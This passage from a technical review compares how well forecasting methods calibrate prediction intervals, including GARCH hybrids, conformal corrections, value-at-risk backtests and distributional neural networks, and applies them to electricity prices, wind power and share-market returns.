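| Convolutional, quality-driven loss | 88.2% | 27.8 | 49.4 | 85.8% | 37.6 | 52.4 |
| LSTM, pinball loss | 27.4% | 15.8 | 262.6 | 89.5% | 36.2 | 48.2 |

During the shock, ARMA with the GARCH variant had the best interval score, but its intervals covered too few outcomes, and the Kupiec test rejects its coverage at the 5% level. Schlueter and colleagues rank the perceptron with quality-driven loss first because they treat coverage as the main criterion. During the shock, the perceptron's intervals were 49% wider than the ARMA model's and its interval score was 12% worse. After the shock, its intervals were more than twice as wide as the ARMA model's and covered 98% of outcomes, so its good coverage during the shock may be due more to its intervals being wide in general than to their adjusting to volatility.

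The LSTM failed because prices rose far above the upper limits of its prediction intervals. Its training data had no examples of prices at the new level. When Schlueter and colleagues added an artificial price peak to that data, the LSTM performed about as well as the other networks.

Differences in coverage after the shock are less informative because the standard error over 60 days is almost 4 percentage points. Schlueter and colleagues conclude that the models overestimated the variance in this period, although six of the seven still covered less than 90%. Both can be true if the intervals were too wide on most days but missed a few large price moves.

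None of these models is a hybrid. The comparison supports using GARCH in the design, because a variance equation with few parameters adapted to unprecedented volatility better than most networks that had to learn interval widths from calmer data. It provides no evidence that a learned point forecast would improve on ARMA. A network that cannot follow prices to a new level would also make biased point forecasts. GARCH would count that bias as extra variance and widen the interval, but the interval would still be centred on the wrong value.

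### Newer tests on load, power prices and wind

In *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, Halkiewicz (2026) forms prediction intervals by ranking recent held-out errors, with or without first dividing them by a GARCH volatility. For ARMA-GARCH forecasts of two share indices and the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, this scaling made the intervals only marginally narrower at the same coverage.

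The short error record may have left little for GARCH to improve. The best record length for these financial series was 17 errors, the shortest tested, and a record that short already adapts to changes in volatility. It also lowers coverage slightly. The method uses the 16th smallest of the 17 errors, and if the errors are exchangeable, a new one falls below that value with probability 16/18, or 88.9%. Measured coverage was 88.3% to 89.0%, so the small shortfall from 90% is about what this calculation predicts.

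The GARCH calculation failed numerically on European electricity load because the values were so large, around 70,000 megawatts. Rescaling the data before fitting would probably have avoided this, so the failure is not evidence against using GARCH for load.

Halkiewicz also excluded adaptive conformal inference because its coverage drifted towards 0% or 100%. The paper prints the method's update as qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + γ(α − missₜ). If q is the half-width, the sign is reversed, so every miss narrows the next interval and makes another miss more likely. That would produce the drift. Cho and Matteson's tests did not show it.

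A normal distribution can be adequate for electricity prices when the volatility forecast is good. *Forecasting of volatility and risk premia in electricity markets* (2026) multiplies a weekly volatility forecast by 1.96 to get 95% bands for the part of the price that a separate model leaves unexplained. Coverage averaged 94.7% across the hours of the day. The method is close to the hybrid design, but average coverage does not measure local coverage.

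Price spikes are a particular problem for methods that correct only average coverage. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) tested 90% intervals for British day-ahead prices over a full year. When the price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour, the intervals from an LSTM trained for quantile regression covered only 12% of outcomes. Conformal recalibration corrected the LSTM's average coverage but raised coverage in these hours only to 19%, because it moved the limits by the same amount in every hour.

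Combining the LSTM with a quantile regression forest and a linear benchmark raised coverage of the expensive hours to 65% without increasing the average interval width. The forest helped because it derives its quantiles from past prices, including past spikes. Even a perfect forecast would cover fewer than 90% of hours selected for their extreme outcomes, but this selection cannot explain such large differences between methods. A GARCH scale might widen the intervals after the first expensive hours, though the study did not test one.

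Online correction seems worthwhile when a model's intervals have not adjusted to changes in the data. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), boosted trees learned their error spread mostly from a period of lower electricity use, and their nominal 90% intervals covered only 63% to 82% of outcomes in three forecasting tasks. An online correction raised coverage to 87% or 88%. When applied to a convolutional network whose intervals already followed the changes, it changed coverage by less than one percentage point but widened the 24-hour intervals from 10.9 to 12.6 kilowatts and increased the CRPS by 5%.

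Newer conformal methods are designed to reduce this drawback. On electricity demand in Ordos, China, *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several online corrections and obtains narrower intervals than with a single correction, while keeping rolling coverage close to 90%. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives more weight to similar past conditions when forecasting the volatility of exchange-traded funds. Every method in that test still had lower coverage when the VIX was high.

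In wind power, weather forecasts provide another way to anticipate volatility because they indicate when errors are likely to be large. Somers tested six forecasters at two British wind farms. Conformal correction brought average coverage close to 90%, but several forecasters' intervals still covered too few outcomes in high winds and too many in low winds. Adaptive rules did not solve this problem at longer horizons. Even the best rule in hindsight, which improved the interval score by 3.5% half an hour ahead, worsened it by 1.0% a day ahead.

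Correcting the intervals separately for low, medium and high forecast wind worked better. Day-ahead coverage when high wind was forecast rose to between 87% and 92% for every forecaster, and the intervals became 2% to 4% narrower on average. But in 16% of the periods with high winds, the weather forecast was for only medium wind. Coverage in those periods was about 55%, with or without correction.

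## Backtests of financial loss limits

Value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability (usually 1% or 5%), is the lower end of a prediction interval for the return, with the sign reversed and no upper end. For a hybrid forecast of tomorrow's return, the 99% value at risk is

VaR = −[ŷ + ē + σₜ₊₁ q(0.01)],

where q(0.01) is the 1% quantile of the standardised errors. Suppose the expected return is 0.04% and the forecast standard deviation is 1%. If the errors follow a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, q(0.01) is −2.61 and the limit is 2.57% of the portfolio's value. With normal errors it is 2.29%. At the 95% level the order reverses, and the t distribution gives a limit of 1.52% against 1.60% for the normal.

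Finance has the longest record of testing GARCH with t or generalised error distributions, partly because daily prices go back decades and partly because regulators make banks compare their loss limits with actual losses. Under the Basel banking rules, a bank has to hold more capital if it has too many breaches (days on which the loss exceeds the limit) in a one-year backtest (Schmitt, 2026, *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*).

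### Why the point forecast matters so little

Daily returns are almost unpredictable. Pokou, Sadefo Kamdem and Benhmad note in *Bridging Econometrics and AI* (2025) that models trained on squared error mostly forecast returns close to the historical average and miss the large moves in both directions.

Calibration depends almost entirely on the scale and the tail of the error distribution, because the point forecast has little effect. Even if a learned model explained 1% of the variance of daily returns, which is a generous assumption, the standard deviation of the errors would fall by only 0.5%, and the average limit in the example above would fall from 2.57% to 2.55%. The forecasts would vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On a day when the forecast is one standard deviation below average, a limit set without using the forecast has a breach probability of about 1.1%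 instead of 1%. A scale that is 10% too small raises the breach probability to about 1.5% every day.

### What a year of data can show

A correct 99% limit has an expected 2.5 breaches in 250 trading days. The Kupiec test accepts any number from one to six at the 5% level, so limits with quite different true breach rates usually pass:

| True breach rate | Chance of passing the Kupiec test over 250 days |
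|---|---|
| 0.5% | 71% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 37% |

A bank whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as stated would pass in three years out of four. Even a correct limit fails in almost one year in ten, mostly because a year without a breach also counts as a failure. These figures assume that breaches are independent.

### Seven years of GARCH limits with t errors

Schmitt's test is more informative because it covers 1,751 trading days, from January 2018 to December 2024, including the 2020 crash. It uses an index of the whole US share market. One set of loss limits came from a GARCH(1,1) model with t-distributed errors, refitted every 21 days to the latest ten years of returns. Another came from boosted trees trained on past returns, volatility and price ranges by quantile regression, a method that assumes no distribution.

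Schmitt then corrected both sets of limits with conformal methods. Each past day's score is its loss minus its limit. If the limit was 2.5% and the loss was 3.1%, the score is 0.6 percentage points. Scores are negative on most days. The simplest correction takes the 99% quantile of recent scores, slightly raised to allow for the finite sample, and adds it to tomorrow's limit as a buffer. The time-weighted version gives more weight to recent scores. The regime-weighted version also gives more weight to days on which recent volatility was similar to today's.

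The other corrections adjust the limits in response to breaches. Adaptive conformal inference works as in the rolling tests above, and its aggregated version combines several step sizes, weighted by their recent performance. Conformal PID control tracks the quantile directly and also corrects for the accumulated excess of breaches. The table shows the results at the 99% level, with limits as a percentage of portfolio value.

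| Correction | Breach rate, GARCH-t | Average limit, GARCH-t | Breach rate, boosted trees | Average limit, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94% | 2.60% | 4.05% | 1.98% |
| Recent scores, equal weights | 0.97% | 3.29% | 0.91% | 3.72% |
| Time-weighted | 0.86% | 3.25% | 0.91% | 3.75% |
| Regime-weighted | 0.63% | 3.81% | 0.80% | 3.13% |
| Adaptive conformal | 1.14% | 3.30% | 1.14% | 3.79% |
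| Aggregated adaptive | 1.54% | 2.99% | 1.66% | 2.99% |
| PID control | 1.09% | 3.42% | 1.26% | 3.08% |

Without correction, losses exceeded the GARCH-t limits on 34 days instead of the expected 17.5. The Kupiec test clearly rejects this breach rate, although a single year at the same rate would usually have passed. At the 97.5% level, the breach rate was 3.88% instead of 2.5%. Fitting a t distribution therefore did not calibrate the tail, even with ten years of data for each fit. The boosted trees had four times the intended number of breaches.

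Most of the corrections brought the breach rate close to 1%, but they made the GARCH-t limits about a quarter larger. Much of that increase was unavoidable, because if the tail has the shape of a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a limit with a breach rate of 1.94% has to grow by about 21% to bring the rate down to 1%.

With adaptive conformal inference, both forecasters had a breach rate of 1.14%, but the average GARCH-t limit was 13% smaller than that of the trees. The regime-weighted trees had an even smaller limit, so neither forecaster was consistently better. Schmitt does not report pinball losses, which would have combined breaches and limit size in a single score.

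GARCH had a clearer advantage in the timing of its breaches. Schmitt used the dynamic quantile test, which checks whether past information predicts breaches. It covers more than the Christoffersen test, which checks only for day-to-day clustering. Four of the six corrected GARCH-t limits passed at the 99% level, compared with one of the six for the trees. Limits from historical simulation over the last 500 days failed under every correction, because a buffer cannot make up for a forecast that barely responds to volatility. Only the regime-weighted GARCH-t limit passed at 97.5%, where the test is harder to pass because there are more breaches to reveal a pattern.

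Schmitt repeated the exercise on sixteen US share portfolios without retuning the corrections. The breach rates of the uncorrected GARCH-t limits missed the target by an average of 0.72 percentage points. Time weighting reduced this to 0.16 and adaptive conformal inference to 0.11. Four portfolios passed the dynamic quantile test without correction, and thirteen passed with either method. All sixteen are in the same market and share its crashes, so they amount to far fewer than sixteen independent tests.

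### Breaches that come on calm days

In the sixteen portfolios, the excess breaches of the uncorrected GARCH-t limits came from calmer days. The breach rate in the most volatile fifth of days was only 0.89%. Even after time weighting, the index had eight breaches in the calmest fifth of days, where 3.5 were expected, and two in the most volatile fifth.

GARCH's delayed response is a likely reason. After a quiet month the limit is low, so the first large loss exceeds it. An additive buffer suits this pattern because 0.65 points raises a calm-day limit of 1% by 65%, but a crisis limit of 5% by only 13%.

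By contrast, historical simulation's limits were still breached too often on volatile days after adaptive conformal inference. The breach rate on the index was 2.29% in the most volatile fifth of days, compared with 1.14% with time weighting and 0.86% with regime weighting. Regime weighting is therefore most useful for a forecaster that adapts slowly. It made the GARCH-t limits too cautious. Schmitt's 95% confidence interval for the breach rate was 0.17% to 0.80%, below the 1% target.

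Some of this caution follows from the finite-sample correction. If W is the sum of the weights on past scores, the method takes the quantile of those scores at level 0.99 × (1 + 1/W), capped at 1. When W is 99 or less, this is the largest score in the window. Weights that decay by 1% a day add up to only about 99, however long the record, so a correction whose weights decay quickly has too few effective observations to estimate a 1% tail. When Schmitt used that decay rate with historical simulation, the breach rate fell to 0.29%, but the average limit rose to 7.44%.

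Schmitt also proves a lower bound on coverage. The bound is below the target by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of the scores differs between past days and today. This gap shrinks if the weights favour similar and recent days, but it does not disappear with more data, unlike the long-run error of adaptive conformal inference.

### Correcting each tail separately

Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, tested how the symmetry of the t distribution affects loss limits on three exchange-traded funds. SPY follows the S&P 500, TQQQ is a leveraged fund linked to the Nasdaq-100, and XLE holds US energy shares. The data run from 2018 to 2025 for SPY and 2019 to 2021 for the other two.

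Cuonzo and Deliu forecast returns with a GARCH(1,1) model with a constant mean and t-distributed errors. They aimed for 80% intervals with 10% of outcomes in each tail, so the lower end is a 90% value at risk, much less extreme than the limits banks use. In all three funds, too many returns fell below the GARCH interval and too few above it.

Standard two-sided conformal corrections left the same imbalance because they control only the total number of misses. Cuonzo and Deliu instead ran a separate correction for each tail, with its own scores and adaptive miss rate. This brought the lower tail closest to its target in every fund. They present the fund results as graphs without giving breach rates, so the exact sizes of the shortfall and the improvement are not available.

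One of their simulations used series in which each value depends on the previous one and the noise follows a strongly skewed t distribution. The intervals were nominally 90%, with a target of 5% in each tail.

| Method | Below the interval | Above the interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 6.3% | 0.0% | 3.02 |
| Adaptive conformal, both tails together | 9.9% | 0.0% | 2.23 |
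| Adaptive conformal, each tail separately | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2.63 |

The joint correction achieved the right total coverage, but the miss rate in the lower tail was nearly twice the intended rate. This made it a worse loss limit than the uncorrected normal interval. Correcting each tail separately fixed the miss rates in both tails and widened the interval by 18%. When the noise was normal, separate corrections widened it by less than 1%.

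The simulated noise has a skewness of about −2.1, whereas Pokou and colleagues report −0.25 for daily returns on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies. The benefit for a share index should therefore be smaller. Cuonzo and Deliu did not test a GARCH model with skewed errors, which might have removed much of the imbalance without any conformal step.

### Networks that learn the whole return distribution

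A neural network can also learn the scale and the tail directly. Herrig (2023), in *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks*, trained small LSTMs to take the last ten daily returns and forecast the next day's return as a mixture of two or three normal distributions. A mixture can be skewed and heavy-tailed because one component can represent calm days and another turbulent ones. Herrig simulated 100,000 returns from each forecast and used their 1% quantile as the loss limit. In one two-component version, Herrig added a penalty to stop either component from taking nearly all the weight.

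The benchmarks included historical simulation and GARCH(1,1) with generalised error distributions, which fitted all three share indices better than normal errors did. Each test lasted two years, so a correct 99% limit should be breached about five times. The table gives the number of breaches and marks limits that fail the joint test of breach rate and clustering at the 5% level.

| Index and period | Historical simulation | GARCH | Two components | Two components, penalised | Three components |
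|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100, 2017–2018 | 11 (fails) | 7 | 0 (fails) | 7 | 2 |
| S&P 500, 2017–2018 | 10 | 11 (fails) | 12 (fails) | 4 | 2 |
| EURO STOXX 50, 2017–2018 | 7 | 7 | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
| FTSE 100, 2021–2022 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| S&P 500, 2021–2022 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 0 (fails) |
| EURO STOXX 50, 2021–2022 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

On the S&P 500 in 2017 and 2018, two of the networks had far fewer breaches than GARCH and passed, while GARCH failed. On the EURO STOXX 50 in the same years, all three networks overstated the risk so much that they had no breaches, while GARCH and historical simulation passed. GARCH passed five of its six joint tests, and the networks passed 12 of 18.

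GARCH failed because the Kupiec test found too many breaches of its limits on the S&P 500 in 2017 and 2018 (p = 0.02). The Christoffersen clustering test never rejected the limits. GARCH's ten breaches on the FTSE 100 in 2021 and 2022 are borderline. Herrig reports a p-value of 0.05 and counts this as a pass, but the Kupiec statistic is 3.85, just above the rejection threshold of 3.84.

Pooling the six tests is misleading for the two-component network without the penalty. Its 28 breaches in 3,021 days give a rate of 0.93%, which looks almost perfect, but two of the tests had no breaches and one had 12.

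The networks that failed on the EURO STOXX 50 had barely learned to respond to volatility, and their limits stayed nearly constant. Herrig suggests that they had too little training data, 2,189 days compared with more than 3,000 in every other test. The period may also have mattered, because the data began in March 2007 and included both the financial crisis and the eurozone crisis. A nearly constant limit learned from those years would be too high for a calm market. Across all six tests, the GARCH limits had a higher correlation with the volatility of losses over five days than any network's did.

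The comparison was unequal in both directions. Herrig fitted GARCH to only the latest 250 returns, while the networks trained on up to 4,565. On the other hand, Herrig trained each network from three random starting points, which sometimes gave very different results, and kept the best. This favours the networks if the choice took the test results into account, because a bank would have to choose before seeing the outcomes.

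### Planning the width several days ahead

Bellman conformal inference is an earlier attempt to improve on adaptive conformal inference, which ignores how wide the next interval will be. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bellman Conformal Inference*, choose today's nominal miss rate by looking three days ahead. Each day the method minimises

expected total width + λ × expected excess of the miss rate over its target.

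The weight λ rises after a miss and falls after a hit. If λ passes a set maximum, the method issues an infinitely wide interval, which ensures that the long-run miss rate meets the target for any series. In practice, the method allows a slightly higher risk of a miss on days when covering the outcome would take a very wide interval.

Yang and colleagues tested prediction intervals on about 15 years of daily data for Amazon, AMD and Nvidia shares. A transformer, a type of neural network, forecast the mean and standard deviation of the return, and GARCH(1,1) with normal errors forecast the squared return. The transformer's intervals were poorly calibrated, and planning ahead shortened them most. The GARCH intervals were already nearly calibrated on average, and ordinary adaptive conformal inference gave the shortest intervals for that model. The results can't be used to rank GARCH against the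 transformer, because the two models forecast different quantities. They are also of little use for assessing loss limits, because the intervals are two-sided.

### A learned mean with the same GARCH errors

The most direct test of a hybrid loss limit would fit the same GARCH model, with t or generalised error distributions, once to the errors of a learned forecast and once to returns minus a simple average. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Cuonzo and Deliu kept the mean constant, and Herrig's networks replaced the whole distribution. Parrella and Wu varied the mean, but their intervals were for volatility, not returns. These studies therefore provide no breach rates, Kupiec tests or Christoffersen tests that isolate the value of a learned mean.

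Some financial "hybrids" use machine learning for a different purpose. Pokou and colleagues keep the average return as the centre, compute a GARCH or GJR-GARCH limit, and train a classifier to predict whether the next day is high-risk or low-risk. The final limit is

(1 + b₂) × VaR on days the classifier labels high-risk, and (1 − b₁) × VaR on the others,

where b₁ and b₂ are positive constants set by calibration. The classifier learns by reinforcement learning, with larger rewards and penalties for its high-risk predictions because high-risk days are the minority. Pokou and colleagues report fewer breaches and lower capital requirements on the Euro Stoxx 50. Any such gain comes from a better scale, so it is no evidence for a learned point forecast.

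Counting breaches would be a poor way to run the missing test, because detecting a difference between breach rates of 1.0% and 1.1% at two standard errors takes about 39,600 trading days, or nearly 160 years. A learned mean might not even change the average breach rate, because GARCH fitted to returns around a simple average already includes the predictable part in its variance estimate. The pinball loss would be more sensitive, since it also depends on whether the limit moves in the right direction from day to day. But if the learned mean explains 1% of the variance in returns, the expected loss falls by only about 0.5%, so this test would also need long records from many markets.

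## Hybrids against networks that learn the whole distribution

A hybrid fits a forecaster and then a distribution for its errors, whereas a distributional network needs only one fit because its last layer outputs the parameters of a distribution instead of a single number. The width of the network's interval can therefore depend on every input, such as tomorrow's forecast wind, while most hybrids set the width from past errors alone. Earlier results for distributional networks were mixed. A network with normal output scored slightly better than EasyUQ on AI weather forecasts, but Herrig's mixture networks failed their share-index backtests twice as often as GARCH.

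### How a network outputs a distribution

A network for day-ahead power prices with Johnson's SU output has four outputs for each hour, for location, scale, skewness and tail weight. That makes 96 outputs for a day. The earlier layers can be the same as in a network that forecasts single prices. Training usually maximises the likelihood, though it can minimise the CRPS instead. With normal output, the loss for one outcome is the normal log-likelihood given earlier, with its sign reversed:

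ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

For an error of 6, this loss is 3.10 if σ = 3, 2.29 if σ = 6 and 2.61 if σ = 12. It is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. A well-trained network learns a σ that suits similar cases, because it cannot match every error. If the network overfits, it fits σ to the individual training errors, and its intervals on new data are then too narrow.

The loss also affects the centre, μ. Each error pulls on μ in proportion to (y − μ)/σ², so tripling σ cuts that pull to a ninth. This helps if a case really is noisy, but if the error is large only because the network has not yet learned the pattern, a high σ slows the learning.

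Shape parameters are harder to learn than the scale because the network can account for a few large errors with either a larger σ or heavier tails. In *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) trained networks with three outputs a, b and c, which give a t distribution with location a, scale exp(b) and degrees of freedom 1 + ln(1 + exp(c)). The last formula keeps the degrees of freedom above 1 so that the mean exists.

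Pourkamali-Anaraki compared 90% intervals from networks that output a t distribution with those from quantile regression, dropout (which switches off random neurons and repeats the forecast), and networks that output a normal distribution. None of these alternatives is a hybrid. With identical architectures, the t networks consistently had narrower intervals than the normal ones while keeping proper coverage.

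One simulation shows where the gain comes from. The noise was normal, but a tenth of the training cases received extra noise with three times the standard deviation of the ordinary noise. With unlimited data like this, a network with a normal output would learn a standard deviation 1.38 times that of the ordinary noise. Its 90% intervals would be 16% too wide and would cover 93% of outcomes from the same mixture. Its 99% intervals would be too narrow, covering only about 97%, as in the earlier example of a normal fit to heavy-tailed errors.

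### The Johnson's SU network for German power prices

Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, tested networks that output normal or Johnson's SU distributions. They used 554 days of German prices, from mid-2019 to the end of 2020, as the test period and retrained the networks every day on the previous four years. They compared these networks mainly with point forecasts from a linear model and a neural network, which they converted to quantile forecasts by quantile regression on the last 182 days of forecasts.

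In Uniejewski's tests on similar prices, the loss from quantile regression was within about 1% of the loss with Johnson's SU errors, so quantile regression was a fair substitute for a fitted error distribution.

Marcjasz and colleagues tuned each type of network four times, trying 2,048 combinations of settings each time. The best networks from the four runs had errors within 2% of one another on the tuning data, but their CRPS on the test data differed by up to 10%. The distributional networks did better than quantile regression on the point networks' forecasts only when they were averaged, and did worse individually.

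The width of the interval also depends on how the networks' forecasts are averaged. Suppose one network forecasts a normal distribution centred on 90 euros and another forecasts one centred on 110, both with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks and a 90% interval from 84 to 116, while averaging the quantiles gives a single peak at 100 and an interval from 92 to 108.

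The table shows the CRPS, without the usual factor of two, and for how many of the day's 24 hours the intervals passed the Kupiec test. For 90% intervals, passing requires coverage between about 87.5% and 92%.

| Method | CRPS | Hours passed, 50% interval | Hours passed, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's or last week's price, resampled errors | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
| Linear model, quantile regression | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
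| Point network, quantile regression | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
| Normal output, averaged quantiles | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Johnson's SU output, averaged probabilities | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| Johnson's SU output, averaged quantiles | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

The best Johnson's SU version had a CRPS 7% lower than quantile regression on the point network, which used the same candidate inputs and tuning procedure. About half of that gain came from having the network learn a distribution, and the rest from using Johnson's SU instead of a normal distribution. But the normal version passed the 90% coverage test at more hours (20) than the Johnson's SU version (13).

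Averaging probabilities instead of quantiles barely changed the CRPS but cut the number of hours passed from 13 to 4, probably because it made the intervals too wide. The crude forecast in the first row had by far the worst CRPS but the best coverage, because its resampled errors correctly reflected how inaccurate it was.

### The same network in the energy crisis

Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron (2024), in *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, extended the test to the end of 2023 and added Spain. Their comparison includes a true hybrid, although its forecaster is linear. It adds normally distributed errors to the forecasts of a lasso regression with about 250 inputs. They fitted their standard deviation separately to the last 28, 56, 91 and 182 days of held-out errors and averaged the four distributions.

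They also applied quantile regression, conformal prediction and isotonic distributional regression (the technique behind EasyUQ) to the lasso forecasts, and averaged the three resulting distributions. The Johnson's SU network kept the settings Marcjasz and colleagues had tuned on German data for 2015 to 2018. The CRPS again omits the factor of two.

| Market and period | Normal errors | Quantile regression | Average of three methods | Johnson's SU network |
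|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.408 | 1.350 | 1.310 | 1.342 |
| Germany, 2021 | 4.370 | 4.189 | 3.970 | 5.395 |
| Germany, 2022 | 10.878 | 10.651 | 10.199 | 13.375 |
| Germany, 2023 | 4.641 | 4.422 | 4.215 | 5.265 |
| Spain, mid-2019 to 2020 | 1.018 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| Spain, 2021 | 4.166 | 4.034 | 3.832 | 4.627 |
| Spain, 2022 | 7.412 | 7.136 | 6.983 | 8.299 |
| Spain, 2023 | 4.735 | 4.723 | 4.369 | 4.379 |

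In the first period, the network had a lower CRPS than the hybrid in both markets. In Germany, its pinball loss for the 20 most extreme percentiles was 20% lower, so the learned shape was most useful in the tails. This advantage disappeared when prices rose in 2021, and the network's loss in the German tails in 2021 and 2022 was almost 40% higher than the hybrid's. Over the whole test, the hybrid's CRPS was 16% lower than the network's in Germany and 5% lower in Spain, and both differences were statistically significant.

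The comparison does not isolate the effect of the error distribution, because the network and the lasso regression also had different centres. The first German period shows how much the centre matters. Marcjasz and colleagues had reported a CRPS of 1.662 for quantile regression on the averaged linear forecasts and 1.304 for the network. Lipiecki and colleagues lowered the first figure to 1.350 by transforming the prices and estimating the linear model more carefully. The network's CRPS rose to 1.342, mainly because the official data on past renewable forecasts had changed. Its lead over quantile regression therefore shrank from 22% to less than 1%, mostly because the linear model's point forecasts improved.

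The study does not report interval coverage, so it does not show whether the hybrid was well calibrated during the crisis or only better than the network.

Averaging the three methods reduced the CRPS by about 4% compared with the best single method in each market, and by 7% to 8% compared with normal errors. Isotonic distributional regression contributed most to the average, even though it was not the best single method in Germany. Its distributions differed most from the others, so its mistakes were more likely to cancel theirs.

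Averaging over error windows also helped. Lipiecki and colleagues added normal errors to a simple forecast that repeats an earlier price, first with a 182-day window and then with all four windows. Only the error distribution changed. Using four windows lowered the CRPS by 1% to 5% and the loss in the extreme percentiles by 3% to 11%. Short windows react quickly to a change in volatility, and a mixture of normal distributions with different spreads has heavier tails than a single normal distribution.

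The hybrid's practical advantage is that an analyst can refit its error distribution every day with very little computing time. Conformal prediction, which involves similar computation, took 10 to 15 seconds for the whole four and a half years. The network took over six hours, and retuning it once would have taken two to three weeks.

### Retuned networks and foundation models

Lipiecki and Weron (2026) tested the Johnson's SU network more fairly in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*. They retuned it every year on the preceding year's data, with 500 trials in each of four runs, and compared it with nine foundation models in Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025.

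The study has no parametric hybrid. Its closest substitute takes the forecasts of a lasso regression or of Mitra, a foundation model that outputs only point forecasts, and adds conformal intervals based on one year of held-out errors.

Unlike the time-series foundation models described earlier, TabPFN learned entirely from artificial tables of data. For each forecast, it receives the inputs and prices of 1,449 past days as examples and outputs probabilities for a set of price ranges, which together form a whole distribution. It needs no further training or tuning for the market.

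The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of the median forecast and the CRPS, both in euros per megawatt-hour. This CRPS includes the factor of two.

| Method | MAE, Germany | CRPS, Germany | MAE, Poland | CRPS, Poland | MAE, Spain | CRPS, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso regression, conformal | 15.93 | 12.23 | 14.86 | 11.44 | 13.33 | 10.06 |
| Mitra, conformal | 15.69 | 12.08 | 14.78 | 11.33 | 12.64 | 9.66 |
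| Johnson's SU network | 14.58 | 10.70 | 14.97 | 10.96 | 12.66 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 11.80 | 14.76 | 10.74 | 12.94 | 9.46 |
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 9.15 | 13.25 | 9.61 | 11.18 | 8.15 |

This time the network beat the lasso regression in all three markets. Retuning is a likely reason, but the regression's training windows and the test years also changed. A one-year error window also adapts slowly after a crisis.

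Two comparisons come close to isolating the effect of learning the distribution. In Poland, the network and the lasso regression had almost the same absolute error, but the network's CRPS was 4% lower. In Spain, the same was true of the network and Mitra. So when the point forecasts were about equally accurate, learning the distribution lowered the CRPS by about 4% compared with intervals based on a year of past errors. A hybrid with a shorter window or a changing scale might achieve part of even this gain.

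TabPFN-3's CRPS was 12% to 15% lower than the network's and its absolute error was 11% to 14% lower, so its advantage came mostly from a more accurate centre. If replacing its distribution with one fitted to past errors raised its CRPS by 4%, a hybrid based on its median would still have a CRPS about 10% lower than the network's. Lipiecki and Weron did not test such a hybrid. Two other foundation models, Moirai-2 and TimesFM-2.5, had a higher CRPS than the conformal lasso regression in every market.

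In a battery-trading test like Uniejewski's, the ranking by profit did not always match the CRPS ranking. The Johnson's SU network earned more than any foundation model in all three markets when the trader set price limits from 50% or 60% intervals, but TabPFN models earned more when the trader set no limits. Lipiecki and Weron report no coverage figures that might help explain the difference.

### Which parameters should depend on the inputs

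A network with Johnson's SU output lets all four parameters change with the inputs, while the typical hybrid changes only the centre, or the centre and the scale. Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026), in *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, examined intermediate choices of which parameters to let vary. They forecast Spanish prices for 2022 to 2024 with linear equations for each parameter instead of a network. They re-estimated the equations on a rolling two-year window, using inputs that included forecasts of demand, wind and solar power.

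The centre and scale depended on the inputs in every version. The versions differed in which distribution they used and in whether its skewness and tail weight could also vary with the inputs. The sinh-arcsinh distribution in the table is another four-parameter family that allows for skewness and heavy or light tails.

| Distribution | Parameters that vary | Pinball loss, 1% | Pinball loss, 5% | Pinball loss, 95% | Pinball loss, 99% |
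|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Centre, scale | 1.87 | 3.92 | 3.41 | 1.55 |
| Johnson's SU | Centre, scale | 3.53 | 5.95 | 3.85 | 1.38 |
| Johnson's SU | Centre, scale, skewness | 1.20 | 3.67 | 3.99 | 1.63 |
| Johnson's SU | All four | 1.13 | 3.53 | 3.41 | 1.29 |
| Sinh-arcsinh | Centre, scale | 1.24 | 3.86 | 4.01 | 1.42 |

A flexible shape again helped most far out in the tails. For 98% intervals, the combined loss at the two ends was 29% lower with a Johnson's SU distribution whose four parameters all varied than with the normal distribution. For 90% intervals, it was only 5% lower, and the sinh-arcsinh distribution's loss was 7% higher than the normal's.

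The evidence that the shape itself should vary is weaker. Johnson's SU with a constant shape had a very high average loss at the 1% level, probably mostly because of a few absurd forecasts from failed fits. The stated uncertainty of that loss is 2.35, compared with 0.02 for the version in which all four parameters vary, and the difference between the two versions in the lower tail was not statistically significant. The sinh-arcsinh distribution also had a constant shape, and its loss at the 1% level was only 10% higher than the best.

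The only outside benchmark was a repeated earlier price with normal errors, which is too weak to represent a good hybrid. Its absolute error was 30% larger than that of the normal model with a changing scale, yet the two had the same combined loss for 98% intervals. Because the normal shape was wrong, a better centre and a scale that varied with the inputs did not reduce this loss. Ciarreta and colleagues do not report coverage.

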